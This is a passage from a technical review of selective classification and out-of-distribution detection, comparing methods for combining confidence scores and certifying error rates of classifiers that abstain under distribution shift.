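No softmax score can determine R(x). Suppose one image has true probabilities of 0.54 for cat, 0.36 for dog and 0.10 for a class absent from training, while another has 0.06, 0.04 and 0.90. A network trained only on cats and dogs rescales the cat and dog probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4 for both images. They therefore get the same MSP, although the second is nine times as likely to belong to the unknown class. Narasimhan and colleagues use such examples to show that relying on MSP can lead to arbitrarily bad decisions, and that the largest logit can fail for the same reason.

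They propose two plug-in estimators, which insert estimates into the optimal formula as if they were exact. The "black-box" estimator needs only ID data. It uses MSP for 1 − e(x) and an existing OOD score s(x) for 1/R(x), which gives the confidence score

MSP − w / s(x)

Here w is the weight on R(x) divided by the weight on e(x). Narasimhan and colleagues prove that the extra loss relative to the optimal rule is at most four times the sum of two average errors: the error in the class probabilities and the error in the probability that an input is ID, in an equal mix of ID and OOD inputs. The bound is loose. If both errors average 0.05, it still allows an extra loss of 0.4.

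The bound also shows that the estimator requires s(x) to approximate a ratio of densities, not just rank inputs in the right order. For example, if s(x) is a feature norm with a mean of 900, halving it to 450 changes 1/s(x) by only about 0.001. Without rescaling, the norm would have almost no influence unless w were very large.

The "loss-based" estimator also uses unlabelled inputs collected during deployment, some ID and some OOD. It works in five steps:

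1. Train the network to classify labelled ID inputs, and train an additional output to distinguish ID inputs from the unlabelled ones.
2. Use the additional output to estimate M(x), the density of the unlabelled inputs at x divided by the density of ID inputs.
3. Average M(x) over inputs that are certainly ID. Where OOD inputs never occur, M(x) equals the ID share of the unlabelled data, m.
4. Calculate R(x) = (M(x) − m) / (1 − m).
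5. Insert the result and the softmax probabilities into the optimal rule.

If m is 0.9 and M(x) is 1.4, then R(x) is 5. Dividing by 1 − m multiplies any error in M(x) by ten, which looks alarming. But if future inputs contain the same share of OOD inputs as the unlabelled data, α equals m and most of the problem disappears. For a fixed ID share, the term w · R(x) simplifies to

((1 − β)/β) · (M(x)/α − 1)

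so the tenfold increase cancels.

Step 3 is less reliable. Narasimhan and colleagues suggest using either prototypical training examples or a random subset of ID data, and their experiments use a random subset. But over random ID inputs, even a perfectly estimated M(x) averages m plus the share of unlabelled inputs that are OOD but lie where ID inputs also occur. If m is 0.9 and half of the OOD inputs lie there, the average is 0.95, and R(x) in the example becomes 9 instead of 5. Such overlap is likely when new classes closely resemble the training classes.

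The unlabelled data must also resemble future OOD inputs. On CIFAR-100, when the OOD inputs in both the unlabelled data and the test set were scene photographs from the Places collection, the loss-based estimator had an area under the risk-coverage curve of 0.199 (lower is better), compared with 0.318 for the better of two black-box estimators. When the unlabelled data contained assorted web images but the OOD test inputs were photographs of house numbers, the loss-based estimator had 0.289 and the better black-box estimator had 0.205.

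### What ID data alone can and cannot teach

A later paper by the same Prague group, Franc, Paplham and Prusa, in *SCOD*, asks whether any method could learn the optimal rule from ID data. They use a slightly different objective, which combines the error rate on accepted ID inputs, with weight 1 − κ, and the share of OOD inputs accepted, with weight κ. (Their symbol for κ is α.) For a required ID share c, the best rule is again e(x) + w · R(x), with

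w = κc / (1 − κ)

The OOD share of the stream does not appear in this formula. Franc and colleagues count this as an advantage, since that share is usually unknown and may change. But the operator still has to consider it when choosing κ, because accepting 10% of OOD inputs matters little if such inputs are rare. Their main experiments use κ = 0.5. At c = 0.9 this gives a weight of 0.9, which is right for a stream with 47% OOD inputs if all mistakes count equally.

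Franc and colleagues prove that no method can learn SCOD from ID data alone in the probably approximately correct (PAC) sense, unless it has only one selector to choose from. PAC learning requires that, with enough training data, a method come arbitrarily close to the optimal rule with probability arbitrarily close to 1, whatever the distributions.

This is because the same ID data are compatible with any OOD distribution. Two selectors could each accept 95% of ID inputs, one by rejecting inputs with a low feature norm and the other by rejecting inputs with a low KNN score. The first will catch OOD inputs that barely activate the network, and the second will catch those that activate it strongly but in unfamiliar directions. We cannot learn from more ID data which kind will occur in the future.

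Franc and colleagues conclude that it is futile to try to learn SCOD from ID data without assumptions about the distributions. KNN and SIRC can still work in practice despite this theorem, because both assume that OOD inputs will have unusual features of a particular kind. They work to the extent that this assumption holds.

Their own method, POSCOD, avoids the theorem by adding an unlabelled mix of ID and OOD inputs, as the loss-based estimator does. It leaves the classifier unchanged and fits a second, small classifier to its features, which estimates the probability that an input comes from the labelled ID set rather than from the unlabelled one. An ordinary logistic model is wrong for this task because it allows probabilities up to 1. If the two sets are equally large and half of the unlabelled inputs are OOD, even a perfectly typical ID input comes from the labelled set with a probability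 of only 2/3. POSCOD therefore uses

P(labelled set | z) = 1 / (1 + a + exp(θ·z + b))

which can never exceed 1/(1 + a). Fitting a along with the other parameters also gives the OOD share of the unlabelled data, so the method needs no set of inputs that are certainly ID. The formula is exact if the features of ID and OOD inputs follow normal distributions with the same covariance. The OOD inputs must also not be a blend that itself contains the ID distribution, or the share has no unique value.

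### Adding or multiplying the density ratio

SIRC multiplies the doubt by 1 plus an exponential term. If that term stands for w · R(x), the two rules rank inputs by these quantities, where lower means more trustworthy:

SIRC: e(x) + w · e(x) · R(x)

Optimal rule: e(x) + w · R(x)

SIRC can reject an input because of its doubt alone, but it multiplies the density ratio by the doubt, so a high ratio has little effect when the doubt is close to zero. SIRC therefore always accepts an OOD input with an MSP of exactly 1, whereas the optimal rule rejects it if R(x) is large enough. Narasimhan et al. and Franc et al. both conclude that SIRC is not optimal in general.

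In a simple case, SIRC's exponential term is proportional to a density ratio. Let u be the number of standard deviations by which the secondary score exceeds its ID mean. If the score is normally distributed for both ID and OOD inputs, with the same standard deviation and an OOD mean one standard deviation lower, then the density ratio is R(x) = exp(−(u + 0.5)). SIRC's usual term, exp(−(u + 3)), is 0.082 times this ratio. With equal costs, that is the right weight when 7.6% of inputs are OOD.

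The table compares the two rules using this same exponential. Each entry is the MSP that an input with an average secondary score would need to rank equally with an input that has an MSP of 0.99 and the given secondary score.

| Secondary score, in deviations from the ID mean | SIRC | Optimal sum, if the ratio is right |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.990 | above every average input |
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
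| −1 | 0.989 | 0.904 |
| −2 | 0.987 | 0.672 |
| −3 | 0.981 | 0.040 |
| −4 | 0.965 | below every average input |

The sum reorders even ordinary ID inputs. This is appropriate if the assumed ratio is correct, because an input two deviations below the mean then has a 27% chance of being OOD, which its MSP of 0.99 does not reflect. But if OOD inputs do not score low, the reordering only makes the ranking worse. SIRC limits this harm by multiplying by the doubt, which keeps confident inputs near the top.

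Narasimhan and colleagues compared SIRC with the black-box estimator on ImageNet, giving both the same secondary scores. They penalized answering an OOD input three times as heavily as an ordinary error and measured the area under the risk-coverage curve on eight OOD sets. With Residual as the secondary score, the black-box estimator beat SIRC on five sets but was worse than MSP alone on the other three. With the feature norm, it was worse than MSP on all eight, by up to 0.096, while SIRC was never more than 0.007 worse than MSP.

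Franc and colleagues compared the sum with SIRC on ImageNet and five OOD sets, using secondary scores of different quality. Their measure averages the combined cost at κ = 0.5 over all ID acceptance rates, so lower is better. The table gives its mean over the five sets, multiplied by 100. MSP alone scored 12.7.

| Secondary score | Weighted sum | SIRC |
|---|---|---|
| R(x) learned from known OOD images, settings tuned on the test set | 5.3 | 6.3 |
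| The same R(x), settings calculated in advance | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| R(x) learned by POSCOD from an unlabelled mix | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| Best existing OOD score, no OOD data | 10.9 | 11.5 |

With tuned settings, SIRC comes within a point of the sum and is slightly better on one of the five sets. Most of its disadvantage in the next row therefore comes from the usual values of a and b, which do not suit a learned density ratio, rather than from the multiplication. In the bottom row, which is the relevant one for an operator who has only ID data, the sum is slightly better on average, but SIRC is better on the two sets where all methods perform worst. A good estimate of R(x) matters far more than the formula. The estimates in the upper rows had an advantage that may not exist in deployment, because the OOD images used to learn the ratio came from the same collections as the OOD test images.

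### The likelihood ratio of right to wrong

Heng and Soh do not separate ID from OOD inputs at all. They treat abstention as a test between two hypotheses, "the classifier is right" and "the classifier is wrong". The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, gives the best test. Among all rules that reject the same share of right answers, the one that accepts the fewest wrong answers sets a threshold on the likelihood ratio

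L(x) = p_right(x) / p_wrong(x)

where p_right and p_wrong are the densities of inputs that the classifier gets right and wrong. By Bayes' rule, L(x) is the odds of a right answer multiplied by a constant, so ranking by L(x) is the same as ranking by the probability that the answer is right. With new-class shift, this ratio is proportional to

α(1 − e(x)) / (αe(x) + (1 − α)R(x))

This gives the same order as the optimal rule for coverage over all inputs at β = 0.5. The likelihood ratio therefore matches the SCOD theory when all wrong answers carry the same penalty, but it cannot penalize an OOD answer more than an ordinary error.

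The approach also covers covariate shift. R(x) is the wrong quantity there, because a painted cat may have a very high density ratio and still get the right label. Covariate shift changes how often each input occurs but not which label is correct for it, so the probability of a right answer at x and the ranking by L(x) stay the same. An L(x) learned before the shift therefore remains valid in principle, although in practice the shifted inputs may lie where there were few examples to learn from.

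### Distances to right and wrong examples

Heng and Soh estimate the likelihood ratio from labelled training examples, split into those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. Their two scores differ in how they measure closeness to each set.

Δ-MDS uses the Mahalanobis distance. For each set, it calculates a mean feature vector per class and one shared covariance matrix. The score is the distance to the nearest class mean of the wrong set minus the distance to the nearest class mean of the correct set:

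Δ-MDS = D_wrong(x) − D_right(x)

If the features in each set follow a single normal distribution, Δ-MDS equals 2 log L(x) plus a constant, so it ranks inputs optimally. This result is only approximate for a classifier with many classes, because the score then uses the nearest of many class means in each set, and the two nearest means may belong to different classes.

Δ-KNN needs no assumption about the shape of the distributions. Let u be the distance from the input to its k-th nearest neighbour among the correctly classified examples, and v the same distance among the wrongly classified ones:

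Δ-KNN = log v − log u

The score is 0.69 if u is 0.4 and v is 0.8, and −0.69 if the distances are swapped. With d feature dimensions, the score approaches (1/d) log L(x) plus a constant if k grows without limit while becoming a vanishing fraction of each set. In practice, Heng and Soh average the log distances to the k nearest neighbours, with k between 25 and 50. They argue that in the same limit, averaging only subtracts a constant.

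Δ-MDS and Δ-KNN measure how close an input is to correctly classified inputs relative to misclassified ones. An input at distances of 30 and 50 from the nearest correct and incorrect means gets the same Δ-MDS as one at distances of 200 and 220, although the second is far from all the training data. An input from a new class may be about equally far from both sets, which puts its Δ-KNN near zero rather than at an extreme. The misclassified set contains no OOD inputs unless someone adds them, so the theory doesn't guarantee that either score will reject inputs from new classes.

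Having few training errors causes a further problem, because p_wrong must then be estimated from very few examples. Suppose a network misclassifies 100 of its 50,000 training images. With k = 50, Δ-KNN averages over 50 of those 100 errors for every input, so v carries little information about the input's own neighbourhood. Δ-MDS needs even more errors. With 2,048 features and errors in each of 1,000 classes, it needs at least 3,048 errors to make the covariance matrix invertible, and many more for a stable estimate. With no errors, neither score can be computed. The few errors that remain may also be unusual, such as images with a wrong label in the data set.

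Heng and Soh tested their scores with less labelled data, using a CLIP model that mislabels about a fifth of ImageNet. With 1% of the training images, which should include roughly 2,500 errors, Δ-KNN combined with RLog still had a slightly lower AURC (0.046) than RLog alone (0.048), while Δ-MDS combined with RLog had 0.105. The test doesn't cover networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. For such a network, an operator could build both sets from held-out labelled images, where errors are more common and more like those in deployment.

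### When a sum of scores is optimal

Heng and Soh recommend adding a logit score to either distance score, as in Δ-KNN + λ · RLog. They justify this with a lemma: if s₁ and s₂ are increasing functions of likelihood ratios L₁ and L₂, respectively, then for any λ, s₁ + λs₂ is an increasing function of L₁ · L₂^λ.

The lemma is false as stated. Let each score be the ratio itself, which is an increasing function of the ratio, and let λ be 1. An input with ratios 4 and 1 has a sum of 5 and a product of 4. An input with ratios 2.4 and 2.4 has a lower sum, 4.8, but a higher product, 5.76, so the sum and the product rank the two inputs differently. The proof avoids such cases by switching to the logarithms of the ratios, whose sums preserve the order of the products, but as explained earlier, that switch can change how a sum ranks inputs.

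The scores Heng and Soh combine are close to logarithms, so the lemma's problem affects their method less. In theory, Δ-MDS is twice a log ratio, Δ-KNN is a log ratio divided by d, and RLog is approximately the log odds. Adding the log ratios with equal weight therefore gives ½ Δ-MDS + RLog, or d · Δ-KNN + RLog. Heng and Soh suggest choosing λ to balance the magnitudes of the scores, which need not give these weights.

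Even with logarithms, the product is the right ratio only under a further assumption. If both scores were optimal for the same classifier and inputs, they would rank all inputs identically, and combining them would gain nothing. L₁ and L₂ must therefore come from two different models of the densities. The proof assumes, without justification, that the true densities are proportional to the product of the two models, with the second raised to the power λ.

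For λ = 1, the assumption holds if the scores are independent among right answers and also among wrong answers. In general, the best use of two scores is to rank by their joint likelihood ratio:

p_right(s₁, s₂) / p_wrong(s₁, s₂) = [p_right(s₁) / p_wrong(s₁)] · [p_right(s₂ | s₁) / p_wrong(s₂ | s₁)]

The last factor measures what s₂ adds once s₁ is known, which may differ greatly from what s₂ achieves alone. Suppose both scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 for right and wrong answers alike, and right answers average 2 higher on s₁ and 1 higher on s₂. The table shows the best weights for different correlations between the scores.

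| Correlation | Best weight on s₁ | Best weight on s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.6 |

At a correlation of 0.5, s₂ adds nothing to s₁, although it separates right from wrong answers by itself. At 0.8, its best weight is negative. Treating the scores as independent would then give an AUROC of 0.89, worse than the 0.92 of s₁ alone, while the best weights give 0.94. Conversely, a score with the same mean for right and wrong answers has a non-zero best weight if it is correlated with s₁. If the spread or the correlation differs between right and wrong answers, the joint ratio contains squares and products of the scores, and no weighted sum of the two is optimal. An operator can't infer these correlations from each score's performance on its own, and has to estimate them from labelled examples of right and wrong answers.

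## Learning the weights and setting the abstention threshold

An operator can learn the weights by running the finished classifier on labelled inputs, recording whether each answer is right, and training a second, much smaller model to predict correctness from the scores. The small model's output is the combined confidence score. The operator still has to choose a threshold for it, and may want a guarantee about the error rate among the accepted answers.

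### Learning from labelled errors

The simplest such model is a logistic regression. For scores s₁ to s_M, it estimates

P(right | s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼsⱼ)))

Training sets the weights β to minimise the log loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. The log-odds are β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼsⱼ, so the model ranks inputs by a weighted sum of the scores. With enough data, it would learn the best weights in the earlier example of two normally distributed scores, such as 1.5 and 0 for a correlation of 0.5.

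Other models can learn rules that are not weighted sums. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, each of which sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether MSP is above 0.9. It can learn that a low KNN score matters only for some values of MSP, but it needs more data than a weighted sum does.

The operator should use held-out labelled inputs, for the same reason as with Δ-KNN, but even these contain few errors. A classifier with 93% accuracy makes about 70 errors on 1,000 images. The fitted weight of a standardised score that is only weakly related to those errors has a standard error of about 0.12. Adding a second score that has a correlation of 0.98 with the first raises the standard error to about 0.6.

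A model fitted only to ID inputs can also give too little weight to a score that detects OOD inputs. If Residual does not separate right from wrong answers on ID inputs, the model will give it a weight near zero, even if a very low Residual is the best available sign of an OOD input. A learned rule therefore needs shifted examples in its training data.

### Learning from shifted examples

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a random forest on a mixture of ID and shifted text. Their question-answering system picks its answer out of a given passage. They trained the system on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on equal numbers of questions from SQuAD and from one of five other collections, including ones based on news articles and trivia. It correctly answered 18% to 48% of the questions in the other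 collections, so the shift was a covariate shift.

The forest's seven inputs were the five largest softmax probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the predicted answer. None of them measures a distance between features. Kamath and colleagues trained the forest on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 questions from one shifted collection, and tested it on a different shifted collection. The table gives the average over all 20 pairs of collections.

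| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| MSP | 48.2% |
| Random forest trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% |
| Random forest trained on SQuAD and shifted text | 56.1% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% |

About 70% of the gain over MSP did not require any shifted examples. Passage length differs between collections, so it acted much like a secondary score, and removing it lowered coverage to 51.7%. Removing all the softmax probabilities lowered it to 24.6%. A random forest trained on the same inputs to detect shifted questions instead of errors reached only 37.9% coverage, because the model still answers many shifted questions correctly. Logistic regression did slightly worse than the random forest.

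The forest had almost no advantage over MSP when the test questions came only from SQuAD or only from a shifted collection. MSP fails on the mixture because the same value corresponds to different accuracy on the two kinds of questions. At an MSP of 0.6, the system was right on about 80% of SQuAD questions but only 45% of shifted ones.

Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, gave a small neural network both kinds of score, including the classifier's confidence, the average distance to the k nearest training examples and three other measures of how unusual the features are. For photographs, they created shifted examples by altering training images with changes such as rotation, and tested on other alterations, such as noise and blur.

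Unlike the other rules described here, the network from Fisch and colleagues is trained to reject inputs on which the classifier's stated confidence is unreliable, whether or not the answer is likely to be wrong. It should accept inputs given a confidence of 0.6 if the classifier is right on 60% of them, but reject inputs given 0.95 if the classifier is right on only 80%. Fisch and colleagues report that this reduced the calibration error among accepted inputs by 18% to 25% compared with typical baselines. They tested it on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and on lung scans from a new hospital. The result does not show that a learned combination is any better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

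In practice, their network minimises an upper bound on the calibration error, so its training does not strictly match this goal. The bound uses the squared difference between confidence and outcome, which averages 0.24 for the first group in the example and 0.18 for the second. Minimising it therefore favours the second group, which the network should reject.

Cen, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil Is in the Wrongly-Classified Samples*, do not learn weights from errors. They assume that the operator has one or five examples of each OOD class. Their FS-KNN method calculates how strange an input is from two cosine similarities:

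d = 1 − (similarity to the K-th closest training example) + (similarity to the K-th closest OOD example)

They then combine d with the softmax uncertainty u. Written so that higher means more confident, the rule is

C = −u − d / (1 + exp(−r(d − d₀)))

As in SIRC, the second score in this rule, called FS-KNNS, has little effect until it becomes unusual, which in this case means that d exceeds d₀. But FS-KNNS adds the two parts instead of multiplying them, so it can reject an OOD input even if its MSP is exactly 1. Cen and colleagues set K, r and d₀ by hand. They advise placing d₀ between the typical values of d for misclassified ID inputs and for OOD inputs, which requires some OOD examples.

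The table shows AUROCs, multiplied by 100, for a ResNet-50 with CIFAR-100 as ID data and TinyImageNet as OOD data. All rows except MSP and ordinary KNN use five examples per OOD class.

| Confidence score | Wrong ID | OOD | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.58 | 90.64 | 90.51 |
| KNN | 83.08 | 94.86 | 93.45 |
| FS-KNN | 79.58 | 97.20 | 95.09 |
| MSP and FS-KNN, sum | 85.85 | 95.27 | 94.14 |
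| MSP and FS-KNN, product | 89.67 | 91.47 | 91.26 |
| MSP and FS-KNN, SIRC | 89.58 | 94.44 | 93.85 |
| FS-KNNS | 87.98 | 96.54 | 95.51 |

FS-KNNS has the best overall score, but SIRC is better on misclassified ID inputs, which made up only 12% of the inputs that should be rejected in this test. With the same AUROCs, SIRC would score higher overall than FS-KNNS if less than about 9% of all inputs were OOD. FS-KNNS also needs more OOD data than "few-shot" suggests. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, so five examples of each make 1,000 images, and they come from the same classes as the OOD test images.

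### Why good probabilities need not rank errors well

A model can predict error probabilities accurately on average and still rank inputs badly. For example, if a classifier is wrong on 7% of inputs, a model that predicts a 7% chance of error for every input is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank them.

Log loss falls when a model separates risky inputs from safe ones, but it falls only a little when the model does so among confident inputs. Suppose half of a group of inputs have an error rate of 0.1% and the other half 1%. Predicting the average, 0.55%, for all of them gives a log loss only 0.002 higher than predicting both rates correctly. If the two rates are 20% and 40%, predicting 30% for all of them raises log loss by 0.024, about eleven times as much. A logistic regression will therefore misorder the most confident inputs if that lets it fit the doubtful ones slightly better. AURC,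 by contrast, gives the most weight to errors among the most confident inputs.

### Choosing a threshold on held-out data

The obvious way to choose a threshold often fails. It takes the lowest confidence threshold at which the error rate among accepted inputs is within the target, measured on held-out, labelled ID inputs. The observed error rate at any one threshold may be low by luck, and the search tends to pick thresholds where it is. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) simulated this procedure with 200 labelled inputs and a target of 5%. The error rate on new inputs exceeded the target in 49% to 73% of trials.

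An operator who only wants a certain coverage doesn't need labels to set the threshold. Fisch and colleagues set it so that the desired share of unlabelled inputs passes. They prove that with n unlabelled inputs, the probability that true coverage falls short of the target by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²). With 1,000 inputs, the probability of a shortfall of five percentage points or more is at most 0.7%.

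### Certifying a maximum error rate

A Clopper-Pearson bound turns a count of errors into an upper limit on the true error rate. Suppose a threshold accepts m held-out inputs, of which k are wrong. The bound U is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would occur with a probability of only δ:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(m, i) · Uⁱ · (1 − U)ᵐ⁻ⁱ = δ

Here C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs out of m. If the threshold is chosen in advance, the bound U falls below the true error rate with probability at most δ over random samples. With no errors, the formula reduces to (1 − U)ᵐ = δ. For example, if all 100 answers are correct and δ = 0.05, then U is 3.0%.

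*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) certifies thresholds for an image classifier by bounding the error rate among accepted images. With entropy as the score, one threshold accepted 846 of 1,000 held-out images, and 15 of the 846 were wrong, an observed error rate of 1.8%. For a δ of 0.05, the upper bound on the true error rate is 2.7%. If the true rate were 2.7%, the expected number of errors would be 23, and 15 or fewer would occur only 5% of the time.

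This calculation is valid for one threshold fixed in advance, but Gogulapati tried 315 rules, one for each combination of 21 thresholds, five scores and three sizes of calibration set (the held-out images used for the bounds). If each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, some of the 315 probably are, and searching for the highest coverage tends to select them. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of rules, reducing it from 0.05 to about 0.00016. The probability that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, so all 315 bounds hold together with at least 95% probability. The corrected bound for the entropy threshold is 4.03%, still below the 5% target.

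The table shows the penalty for trying more rules. The last column follows from the formula for samples without errors, which Zhou and Wang use to work out when a bound can certify anything at all.

| Rules tried | δ for each rule | Bound for 15 errors in 846 | Accepted inputs needed for a 5% target if none is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 2.7% | 59 |
| 21 | 0.0024 | 3.5% | 118 |
| 315 | 0.00016 | 4.0% | 171 |

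The 315 rules reflect Gogulapati's comparison of five scores. An operator who had already chosen entropy and a fixed calibration set would need to correct for only 21 thresholds. The number of accepted inputs required also depends on the bound. For a 10% target and 200 calibration inputs, Zhou and Wang calculate that Clopper-Pearson requires 73 accepted inputs without an error, while the simpler Hoeffding bound would require 380, more than the whole set.

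The certificate holds only if the calibration inputs and future inputs are independent draws from the same distribution, and the operator fixes the classifier, the scores and the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration labels. So the operator cannot certify a logistic regression's threshold on the same images used to fit the regression.

### A test of learned fusion on CIFAR-10

Gogulapati used this procedure to test whether a feature distance improves on MSP and entropy. He trained a ResNet-18 with a single random seed on 45,000 images from CIFAR-10. It reached 92.92% accuracy on the 10,000 test images. He divided the other 5,000 training images into separate sets for choosing the version of the network (2,000), calculating class averages (1,000), fitting the logistic regressions (1,000) and certifying thresholds (1,000). All the images came from CIFAR-10, without corruptions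 or new classes.

The distance score measures how far an input's features lie from the centroid of the predicted class, the average feature vector of that class's correctly classified examples. Before measuring, Gogulapati rescaled each of the 512 features to have a standard deviation of 1. He fitted one logistic regression to MSP and entropy, and another to all three scores. The table shows the results for a target error rate of 5%.

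| Confidence score | AUROC | Errors among the 5,000 most confident test images | Coverage, 250 calibration images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.9230 | 8 | 70.79% | 80.36% | 84.80% |
| Negative entropy | 0.9233 | 8 | 70.84% | 80.56% | 84.82% |
| Centroid distance | 0.8224 | 48 | not certified | not certified | 61.96% |
| MSP and entropy | 0.9235 | 8 | 70.84% | 80.55% | 84.79% |
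| All three | 0.8814 | 34 | not certified | 67.67% | 80.61% |

MSP, entropy and their combination perform almost equally well. Adding the distance lowered the AUROC by 0.042. Gogulapati repeatedly resampled the test images and obtained a 95% interval of 0.035 to 0.049 for this drop, so the choice of test images is unlikely to explain it. The interval doesn't account for variation between training runs.

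With 1,000 calibration images, the observed error rates on the test images were 2.05% for entropy and 2.21% for the three-score fusion, both well below the target. At a 10% target the two scores had nearly the same coverage, but the classifier meets that target even without abstaining, with an error rate of 7.08%.

The results for 250 images depend on very few errors. To be certified after the correction for 315 rules, a threshold must accept at least 171 images with no errors, or at least 220 with one. At 70% coverage, a threshold accepts about 175 of the 250 images, so all 175 must be right. On the test set, the error rate at this coverage was 0.6% for entropy and 1.6% for the three-score fusion. At these rates, the chance that all 175 are right is about 34% for entropy and 6% for the fusion. The fusion was clearly at a disadvantage, but entropy could easily have failed to get a certificate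 too with another sample of 250 images.

Gogulapati offers three explanations for why adding the distance hurt the ranking, but tests none of them. The first is that the distance repeats information already in MSP and entropy. This could explain why the fusion gained nothing, but a redundant score should not make the ranking this much worse. The rank correlation between distance and MSP was also only about 0.39.

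His second explanation, that the logistic regression fits probabilities instead of a ranking, agrees better with the numbers. The three-score fusion had a smaller average gap between predicted and observed error rates than the two-score fusion (0.019 against 0.026) and almost the same squared error, although it ranked errors much worse. Its ranking suffered most among the confident inputs. At 90% coverage it accepted 286 errors, only slightly more than entropy's 281.

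The scale of the inputs may have contributed. MSP averaged 0.981 on the fitting images, with a standard deviation of 0.074. MSPs of 0.999 and 0.99 therefore differ by only 0.12 standard deviations, although the softmax implies a tenfold difference in the chance of an error, and a small difference in distance can reverse their order. The log odds, log(MSP / (1 − MSP)), are 6.9 and 4.6 for the same two inputs, and for a calibrated network they are exactly the quantity a logistic regression estimates. Using them instead of MSP might have prevented much of the damage, but Gogulapati did not try this.

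The fitted weights are hard to interpret. At a given entropy and distance, the three-score model oddly predicts more errors when MSP is higher. This happens because MSP and entropy rank the test images almost identically, so the data determine their joint effect much better than their separate weights.

The third explanation is that the centroid distance is a weak score, so the experiment does not test KNN. A centroid represents each class by a single point. If a class contains two separate clusters, such as sports cars and vans, its centroid may lie between them, far from both. KNN avoids this problem because it uses individual training examples. The centroid distance also ignores correlations between features, unlike the Mahalanobis distance.

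The experiment does not test SIRC either. Unlike the fitted weighted sum, SIRC would have left the order of most ID images unchanged, and the test contained none of the OOD inputs SIRC is meant to reject. Gogulapati says his results do not show whether distances help under shift.

### Why a certificate may fail after a shift

A certificate from ID data limits the error rate on ID inputs that pass the threshold, but even a few OOD inputs can push the error rate among all answers above that limit. Suppose a system answers 85% of ID inputs with a certified error rate of at most 4.03%. If 1% of the stream is OOD and the system answers all of those inputs, the error rate among its answers could be as high as 5.2%.

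A good ranking does not prevent this, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while the certificate depends on a particular threshold. If a shift raised all scores above the old threshold, the system would answer everything, even if every right answer still scored above every wrong one.

In Kamath and colleagues' experiments, at the threshold that gave 80% accuracy on the mixture of SQuAD and shifted questions, answers accepted using MSP were correct 92% of the time for SQuAD questions and 58% for shifted ones. With the random forest, which ranked the mixture better, the figures were 89% and 60%. With either score, a certificate based on SQuAD questions alone would have greatly overstated accuracy on the shifted ones.

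Zhou and Wang measured how often certificates fail when the new inputs come from different groups. In one simulation, they calibrated on three groups and tested on three others. With Clopper-Pearson thresholds, the error rate exceeded its 10% target in 27% of trials, although the certificate allows this in at most 10% of trials. When they mixed the same groups at random, no trial exceeded the target. They found a similar pattern in a detector of AI-generated images. At a threshold certified on pooled data, fakes made up at most 2% of accepted images for the two easiest generators, but 23% to 30% for the two hardest.

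Setting a threshold for each calibration group and using the strictest reduced failures to 1% of trials in the simulation, but coverage fell from 62% to 2%. The method also has no guarantee for groups outside the calibration data. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) similarly notes that separate guarantees for subsets become uninformative when a subset has few examples.

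### Guarantees under covariate shift

Other methods reweight the calibration data to resemble the new inputs. Each calibration input gets the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

where p_old and p_new are the densities of inputs before and after the shift. With g = 1 for accepted inputs and 0 for others, and ℓ = 1 for wrong answers and 0 for right ones, the estimated selective risk is

Σᵢ wᵢgᵢℓᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢgᵢ

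This works under covariate shift if the probability of a wrong answer stays the same for any given input, every kind of new input also occurs in the calibration data, and the weights are accurate.

Large weights make the estimate less certain. Suppose 950 of 1,000 calibration images show daylight scenes and 50 show night scenes, but half of the new images show night scenes. The weights are then 0.53 for day and 10 for night. If the system accepts 40 of the 50 night images and gets them all right, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the night error rate is still 7.2%, before any correction for testing several thresholds. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) warns that large weights may require larger calibration samples, and adds that a guarantee for a threshold chosen from the data would need further control of the errors in the estimated weights.

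*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) uses the same density ratios to calculate an e-value for each new input. The e-value times the input's loss is at most 1 on average, so a large e-value is evidence that the loss will be small. By contrast, *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) does not claim that its theory protects against shift, and uses ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test photographs for ImageNet, only as a stress test.

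A system can also meet any error limit by answering almost nothing. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore certifies a maximum error rate and a minimum coverage together, or issues no certificate. The method uses labelled inputs from before the shift to check the error rate and unlabelled inputs from after it to check the coverage. It assumes covariate shift with density ratios below a known limit.

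Liu and colleagues prove that this limit is not enough. Unless more is known about the weights, no procedure can match the rates possible with known weights, however much data it has. Their practical version assumes that the operator can divide the inputs into groups in advance so that the shift changes only how common each group is. The method issued a certificate in 583 of 1,024 simulated settings when given the exact weights, and in 8 when it had to estimate them. None of these certificates failed. It issued no certificate for the shift from SQuAD to news articles, one of the shifts Kamath and colleagues had studied. A later check suggested that no threshold could reach the required coverage within the error limit.

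Reweighting cannot extend these guarantees to new classes. If a pet classifier receives photographs of cars, its calibration set contains no cars to reweight, and the density ratio is infinite wherever only cars occur. A guarantee would need labelled examples of the new classes, or an assumption about how many of these inputs will arrive and what share of them the score will reject.

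## Results on images from classes the network never learned

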